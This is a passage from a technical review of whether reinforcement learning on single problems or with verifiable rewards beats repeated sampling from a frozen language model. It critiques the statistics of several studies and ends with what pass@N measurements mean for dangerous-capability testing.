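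Barnes used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, and concluded that search beats training. The tasks came from KernelBench, where the goal is to write kernels that run faster than a standard version. Barnes first trained the model on 80 of these tasks, then used the result as the frozen baseline on five new ones. The frozen model drew 64 samples per task, 320 in total. In the training run, the model drew 32 samples per task before each GRPO update, so it had made one update by the time it reached 320 samples. It kept no archive of earlier solutions. Barnes reports the best checkpoint from each run.

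The abstract compares a 90% success rate for best-of-64 with 30.6% for training, but these figures measure different things. The 90% means that 18 of 20 tasks had at least one correct and faster kernel among 64 samples. The 30.6% is the share of individual samples that succeeded, averaged over three random seeds on five tasks. On those five tasks, 39.8% of the frozen model's samples succeeded, so training trailed by 9.2 points on the same measure. The trained runs had a standard deviation of 11.3 points, which gives their average a standard error of about 6.5, so three runs are too few to establish a 9.2-point deficit.

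If one success per task is enough, the two methods tie. Best-of-64 succeeded on all five tasks. In the seed for which Barnes gives a breakdown, the training run also succeeded on all five before its first update. These tasks were too easy for 320 samples to show which method is better at finding a solution.

Barnes also cites an untrained baseline of 31.9%, which comes from a single batch at the start of one run. The same untrained model scored 37.5% in the default run. With 160 samples per batch, chance could produce that difference, so neither figure is a precise baseline.

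On five harder tasks, the trained model finished at 16.3% and the frozen one at 36.9%. But the training run had scored only 17.5% before its first update, when both sides should have been using the same model. So nearly all of the gap existed before training began, and some other difference in the setup must have caused it.

### Did the model lose diversity?

Barnes attributes the poor results to over-sharpening, in which the first updates favour mediocre kernels that happened to work early, and the model stops writing the unusual ones that run fastest. Some evidence supports this. In the default run, the share of successful samples rose from 37.5% to 42.5% after two updates, then fell to 36.3% after the third. Training on the first five tasks also lowered success on the harder five from 17.5% to 7.5%, so what the model had learned didn't transfer.

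Barnes also tested the explanation by measuring how improbable 320 fixed samples were under each checkpoint. The correlation between a sample's improbability and its kernel's speed went from −0.198 before training to −0.275 after eight updates. Barnes reads this as growing confidence in the worst kernels, but a negative correlation means that faster kernels tended to be more probable. Unless the sign is a reporting error, this result counts against over-sharpening.

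The learning rate may explain more. At a tenth of the default rate, 55.0% of samples succeeded after one update, compared with 39.8% for the frozen model, but this was only one run.

TTT-Discover used graded rewards throughout, made its largest gain on a kernel, and had a best-of-N baseline with the same budget of 25,600 samples. Barnes is therefore mistaken in writing that it lacked such a baseline, and in suggesting that it succeeded because its rewards were sparse and so took longer to exploit. The two experiments more plausibly had different results because TTT-Discover trained for 50 steps, favoured exceptional attempts and built on earlier solutions.

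Longer training doesn't necessarily reduce variety. Feng and colleagues tracked a diversity score for the programs TTT-Discover wrote. Between the first and last quarters of training, the average score rose from 290 to 331 on the Erdős problem but fell from 294 to 250 on a circle-packing problem. The score compares only program length, line count and the characters used, so it could miss it if the ideas became less varied. Feng and colleagues' method, CURIO, adds a reward for unusual word choices whose effect on the model's internal state is hard to predict. It raised the diversity score and beat TTT-Discover on five of the six mathematical problems, tying on the sixth.

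### Right-or-wrong rewards with error messages

Some problems don't have graded scores. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) tested single-problem training where each attempt simply passes or fails but also produces feedback, such as an error message. After each attempt, a copy of the model receives the feedback and recomputes the probability of each token in the attempt. Training moves the model towards these revised probabilities, so it can learn which parts of a failed program to avoid before any attempt has passed.

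They used Qwen3-8B on programming questions that it could rarely solve. The comparison gave each method up to 2,750 attempts per question.

| Questions | Best-of-N | Frozen model that sees past feedback | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 hard | 72.3% | 68.4% | 78% |
| 9 very hard | 41.5% | 35.6% | 53.2% |

On the very hard questions, 64 samples from the frozen model had less than a 3% chance of including a solution. Training reached a 22% success rate on these questions with about a third of the attempts that the other two methods needed. It also solved one question that neither of the others solved, on its 321st attempt. But there are only nine very hard questions, so each is worth 11 percentage points, which is nearly the whole lead.

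The frozen model may have done badly with feedback because its prompt filled up after roughly 1,000 attempts and the system then discarded the oldest messages. Training does not have this limit because it stores the lessons in the weights. Hübotter and colleagues also found that showing the model feedback once was not enough. On 78% of the questions, the copy with feedback never produced a correct answer at the start of training.

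The benefit of self-distillation depends on the feedback. When Barnes applied the method to KernelBench, 26.3% of samples succeeded with feedback and 30.4% without it. The extra scoring pass roughly doubled the tokens processed, from 313,000 to 652,000, for the same 320 samples.

### Program discovery without training

A frozen model can also gain from test results if each attempt builds on the last. In *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave models eight examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and asked them to write the program. If the hidden program found prime factors, for example, 12 would give [2, 2, 3] and 30 would give [2, 3, 5]. They then checked whether the answer was right using fifteen further tests that were not available during the search.

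Their system, DIO-Agent, keeps the model's weights frozen and edits earlier programs. It starts with the simplest examples, shows the model which cases failed, and prompts it to try simple constructions before complicated ones. With 40 attempts it scored 63.66%, compared with 40.28% for best-of-40, 25.53% for a majority vote and 14.56% for a single sample.

Dong and colleagues don't explain how best-of-40 chose its answer, so it is unclear whether DIO-Agent beat a perfect verifier. If best-of-40 used the hidden tests, 40.28% is pass@40, and DIO-Agent's iterative search exceeded it by 23 points. If it used the eight visible examples, the true pass@40 could be much higher, because many wrong programs fit those examples. In an analysis of 115 DIO-Agent runs, 73 succeeded and 36 ended with a program that passed every visible example but failed a hidden test.

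The baseline for a single answer from the same model is also inconsistent, at 32.18% in the main results but 14.56% in the comparison with best-of-N. DIO-Agent's prompts are longer too, because each includes several earlier programs and their errors. The experiment is good evidence that feedback and revision help, but it doesn't measure their advantage over perfect selection.

### When each side wins

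The frozen model's chance of success within the budget limits how much training can add. If each sample succeeds with probability 0.1, 64 samples include a success 99.9% of the time and training can add almost nothing, as on the easier KernelBench tasks. If the probability is 0.001, 320 samples include a success only 27% of the time. Training that raised it to 0.01 after the first 160 samples would increase that figure to 83%.

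On a single problem with only pass-or-fail results, the single-question limit rules out such a rise before the first success. TTT-Discover avoided this limit by using graded scores, and self-distillation did so by using error messages.

A model can use richer feedback through weight updates or through its prompt, and neither method was better on both kinds of problem. Notes in the prompt beat weight updates on the mathematical problems, where a few general ideas could guide many attempts. On the hard programming questions, putting raw feedback in the prompt did worse than independent sampling, while training on it did better. Liu and colleagues had the model condense its experience into short notes, whereas the programming test appended the feedback messages until the prompt was full. A frozen model with condensed notes would therefore be a stronger baseline for self-distillation than the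 one it beat.

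## Does training enlarge the set of problems a model can solve, or only make rare successes common?

Training can beat perfect selection from a few samples by making a model's occasional successes routine. Researchers test whether it also lets the model solve new problems by drawing hundreds or thousands of samples per question from both the frozen and the trained model, grading them with a perfect verifier, and comparing pass@N at every N. The trained model should stay ahead at large N if it has learned to solve new problems, but the frozen model should catch up if training has only made rare successes common.

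The frozen model can even overtake the trained one as N grows, because training may lower some solve rates while raising others. In the ten-question example, suppose training raises the solve rate from 0.9 to 0.98 on four questions and from 0.3 to 0.8 on three, lowers it from 0.05 to 0.001 on two, and leaves it at zero on the last.

| Samples | Frozen model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.632 |
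| 4 | 0.665 | 0.700 |
| 16 | 0.811 | 0.703 |
| 256 | 0.900 | 0.745 |

The frozen model overtakes the trained one at six samples, and at 256 its whole advantage comes from the two questions it solves 5% of the time. With unlimited samples the trained model would also reach 0.9, because its success rate on those questions is 0.001 rather than zero. Any claim that training has enlarged or shrunk the set of problems a model can solve therefore depends on N.

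### Ahead at one sample, behind at hundreds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each sampled answer against an answer key or a set of tests, and training makes passing answers more probable. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They used six sets of problems, drawing 128 samples per question on sets such as MATH-500 and 1,024 on AIME 2024.

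The trained models led at N = 1, but the frozen models overtook them at tens to hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the frozen 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine points at N = 128. Two models that other groups had trained to do well on AIME led by nearly 30 points on that test at N = 1, but the frozen models still overtook them. The frozen models also overtook the trained ones in programming, with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and on mathematical problems with pictures.

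Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 problems from the olympiad collection Omni-MATH and held out 821 others for testing. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B over the course of one GRPO run.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
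| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 450 the model had lost 5.2 points of coverage on the test problems, or about 43 problems. It also lost coverage on the training problems, even though the rewards came from their true answers. Its single-answer accuracy on the training problems had more than quadrupled but was still about 25 points below the frozen model's pass@256.

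Short training reduced coverage much less. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the frozen model, and three of the six matched or slightly exceeded it. On MATH-500, all six finished slightly above the frozen model. There is therefore stronger evidence that RLVR adds little coverage than that it always removes some.

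Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On the hardest GSM8K questions that each model solved, the frozen model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed questions that the model could guess without reasoning, the frozen model had one for five of six questions and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but luck seems to have helped both models about equally. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck.

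On two AIME problems, the frozen model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. Yue and colleagues measured the frozen model's perplexity on these answers, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Lower perplexity means the frozen model was more likely to write an answer, and the trained model's answers matched the lower end of the range for the frozen model's own answers. Two problems are too few to support the paper's broader conclusion that every reasoning path already exists in the frozen model.

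Later evidence from easier problems supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. With random sampling, the original model solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. These problems were already well within the model's abilities, so the result is only weak evidence about harder ones.

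By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from a stronger model, stayed above its base model along the whole curve. The limit that Yue and colleagues observed therefore applies to models that learn from their own samples, graded right or wrong, and a model that learns from a teacher's solutions can exceed that limit.

### Why rare solutions disappear

A question gives GRPO no training signal when every sampled answer is wrong. With eight samples per question, this happens 66% of the time at a solve rate of 0.05 and 92% of the time at 0.01. Training on other questions still changes the same weights.

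Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, studied how those changes spill over. Suppose training updates the model on answer y to question x, with a small learning rate η and a GRPO weight A. To a first approximation, the log-probability of another answer y′ to another question x′ changes by

η × K × A

where K is the inner product of the two answers' gradients. K is positive if the weight changes that make y more probable also make y′ more probable, and negative if they make it less probable. Rewarding a correct answer to one question can therefore suppress a correct answer to another.

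To see how often this happens, Nguyen and colleagues kept correct answers that the frozen model had written and tracked their probability during training on about 40,000 mathematics problems. That probability fell. Average accuracy on four test sets kept rising, but pass@256 dropped below the frozen model's after about 300 steps. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the probability of correct answers went with larger drops in pass@128. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a general loss of variety could cause both. Yue and colleagues found that lost variety explains only part of the gap. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the frozen model's, its pass@N improved slightly but stayed below the frozen model's.

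Zhou calls the result pass@k inversion and finds it in the boundary questions, which the frozen model rarely answers correctly but can solve given 256 samples. On those questions, GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points on average over three random seeds. Zhou's remedy, per-problem base anchoring, draws eight answers from the frozen model for each training question. If at least one is correct, training proceeds as usual. Otherwise, training ignores the rewards for that question and penalises the model for drifting from its original probabilities. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on the Omni-MATH test problems.

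| Samples | Frozen model | GRPO | GRPO with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

The GRPO model loses its lead somewhere between 64 and 256 samples, while the anchored model keeps it. Anchoring uses no teacher and no extra feedback, so at least some of the loss under ordinary RLVR is avoidable.

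Zhou's pass@1 and pass@256 figures for the frozen model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both test sets, although the two papers describe training runs of different lengths. The crossing is therefore not an independent replication. Zhou also reports 654 lost boundary questions but only 201 lost questions overall, and these can't both be counts from the same set.

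### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@N overstates the frozen model's ability because many of its rare successes come from faulty reasoning. The paper proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its answer and its chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are correct.

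One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 samples per question. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times. When only the final answer had to be correct, as in ordinary pass@N, the base model caught up with the trained one and in places overtook it. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model was clearly ahead at every N on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The difference was much less clear on MATH-500 and the AMC problems, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

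This finding is the most direct challenge to Yue and colleagues, because it suggests that some problems in the frozen model's coverage were never properly solved. However, the finding depends heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some difficult cases by hand and obtained similar results whether they required one, most or all of the judge's verdicts to be favourable. But repeated verdicts from one model share its biases, and a judge trained to write long, orderly reasoning may score a trained model's style more highly. Each AIME set also has only 30 problems.

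The paper also explains how rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Let sound reasoning lead to the right answer with probability α and faulty reasoning with probability β, and let a share c of the samples contain sound reasoning. In a large group of samples, GRPO's average weights are

(1 − c)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −c(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and c = 0.2, these are about +1.46 and −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning without ever checking it. If shortcuts succeed more often than sound reasoning on some question, the signs reverse. And if c is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reward, so the argument explains how training strengthens good reasoning but not how a model would find it in the first place.

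When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time after 180 steps. A substantial share of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning.

### Does longer training help?

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) reports that RLVR can expand a model's abilities if it runs long enough. According to *RL Grokking Recipe*, ProRL's gains came on tasks the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. ProRL suggests that earlier experiments stopped too soon and stayed within one subject, usually mathematics. But Wen and colleagues note that ProRL also acknowledges some loss of coverage, measured by pass@N. ProRL's large, mixed training set makes it hard to tell what produced the new abilities. In the Omni-MATH run by Yue and colleagues, longer training on one subject reduced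 coverage.

Both effects may occur within a single run. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to a trillion parameters, starting directly from pretrained models, without human-written solutions. They found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening.

A higher limit on response length could also have caused the early rise in pass@1024 by itself. Tang and colleagues raised the limit from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens in the same stage of training, doubling it every 800 steps. Sampling the untrained model with the final limit and a prompt that elicits long answers would help separate the two explanations. Tang and colleagues describe the early gains as the release of dormant abilities, and conclude that reinforcement learning can't supply mathematical concepts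 missing from pretraining.

### What zero successes in N tries can establish

Claims that training produced a new ability usually rest on a frozen model that failed every time. Setting the probability of N straight failures, (1 − p)^N, to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest solve rate that those failures leave plausible at the 95% level:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The limit is 1.2% for 256 failures and 0.29% for 1,024. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also calculates the 1.2% figure. The formula assumes independent samples and a grader that never rejects a correct answer.

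A model can seem unable to solve a problem when it gets too few attempts, even if more attempts would show that the problem is within its coverage. If its solve rate p is 0.0003 per attempt, it has a 74% chance of failing all of 1,024 attempts but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000.

The same uncertainty affects lists of solved problems. On AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues found that a frozen 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. But if two identical models each solve a problem once in a thousand tries, and each gets 1,024 tries, there is a 46% chance that only one will solve it. Some of the four losses could therefore be due to chance, although if chance alone produced four such differences, all four would favor the same model only one time in eight. In a published subset of their programming results,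 the trained model lost four problems and gained one.

### Problems the frozen model never solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* starts from such failures. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on a 2010 computer game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model can't have seen solutions written in it. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours.

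Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of that family's 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Its solve rate on any single puzzle could plausibly still be as high as 2.3%, but the 12,800 failures together limit its average solve rate to about 0.023%. After training on 742 other puzzles from the family, the model solved all 100. Its average solve rate therefore rose more than 4,000-fold, whether training made rare successes common or let the model solve new problems.

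The outside help was partial credit, the reward described earlier for the share of tests passed. The model learned nothing from pass-or-fail rewards alone. Even after the warm-up with partial credit, success stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before rising abruptly. The paper doesn't test how well a frozen model would do by searching with the same partial credit.

Training first on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but this depended on the type of puzzle. Starting with puzzles about matching colour patterns led to near-complete success on the target family, while starting with an equally difficult set that treated the colours as binary numbers did not. On a harder family, the model never wrote a program that passed every test, even with partial credit.

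The paper also tests whether such learning carries over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on single features, such as a rotating box or gravity, the model solved 60–70% of tasks that combined two of them in ways it hadn't practised, compared with almost none before. It still failed on tasks that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly. Within these limits, RLVR did enlarge what the model could do in practice. Unlike a mixed set of olympiad problems, though, the puzzles in one family share a strategy, so discovering it once can make all of them solvable.

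Cai and colleagues used a teacher model to supply the missing successes. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per training question to find the questions that the current model solved rarely or never. The teacher wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these questions, and the model trained on those solutions before continuing with ordinary GRPO. The aim was for the model to succeed at least occasionally, so that GRPO had successes to learn from. If each of G samples is correct with probability p, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, which is roughly Gp when p is small.

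Across five models and three mathematics tests, RLVR with the teacher raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while RLVR without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. Results without the teacher varied widely. Pass@256 fell by 18.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 but rose by 24.4 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, where RLVR did better without the teacher than with it.

Several of the frozen models scored suspiciously low. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 9.2% on MATH-500 with one sample, whereas Zuo and colleagues measured 48.6%. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 15.2%, far below the 83.9% that DeepSeek reported for an older distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. As in the VDS-TTT experiments, part of the apparent gain may come from repairing whatever lowered these scores. The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more credible, because its frozen version scored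 49.8% on MATH-500. With the teacher's help, its pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2024, a gain of four problems, and from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of three. The experiment doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so we can't tell how much the reinforcement learning added.

### What this means for safety tests

Developers who test whether a model can carry out a dangerous task face the same problem of interpretation. A perfectly graded pass@N on a frozen model estimates what someone could achieve with N attempts and a reliable way to recognise success. Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Pooling the 1,000 failures gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on its average solve rate, but the bound for any single task, based on its 50 attempts, is 5.8%. Even at a solve rate of 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 attempts at one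 task would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Whether that person could benefit depends on how easily they can check each attempt. Someone who can run a program and see whether it works can keep trying until one does. Where failures are hard to recognise, pass@N overstates the danger from repeated attempts.

The frozen model's score also doesn't limit what the model could do after further training. A tester who saw Qwen3-4B-Instruct fail 12,800 times on the colour puzzles would have judged the frozen model correctly, but training with partial credit then enabled the model to solve them all. If outsiders can fine-tune a model, a test of what they could achieve with it has to include fine-tuning as well as repeated attempts.

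A failed attempt at fine-tuning is weak evidence too, because it rules out only one training method at one budget. On the same puzzles, a tester who tried only pass-or-fail rewards, or who prepared the model with the binary-number puzzles, would have concluded that it couldn't learn the task. A more informative test would try several methods, including partial credit and a few dozen worked solutions, and report which ones it used.

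Testing only the final trained model can miss abilities that its base model has. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary RLVR reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, so anyone with the original weights and an exact check could have solved more problems than with the trained model. If a developer releases both sets of weights, both need testing at large N. Zhou warns that reporting only pass@1 hides the loss of alternative solutions, which can make a trained model look safer to use with repeated search than it is.
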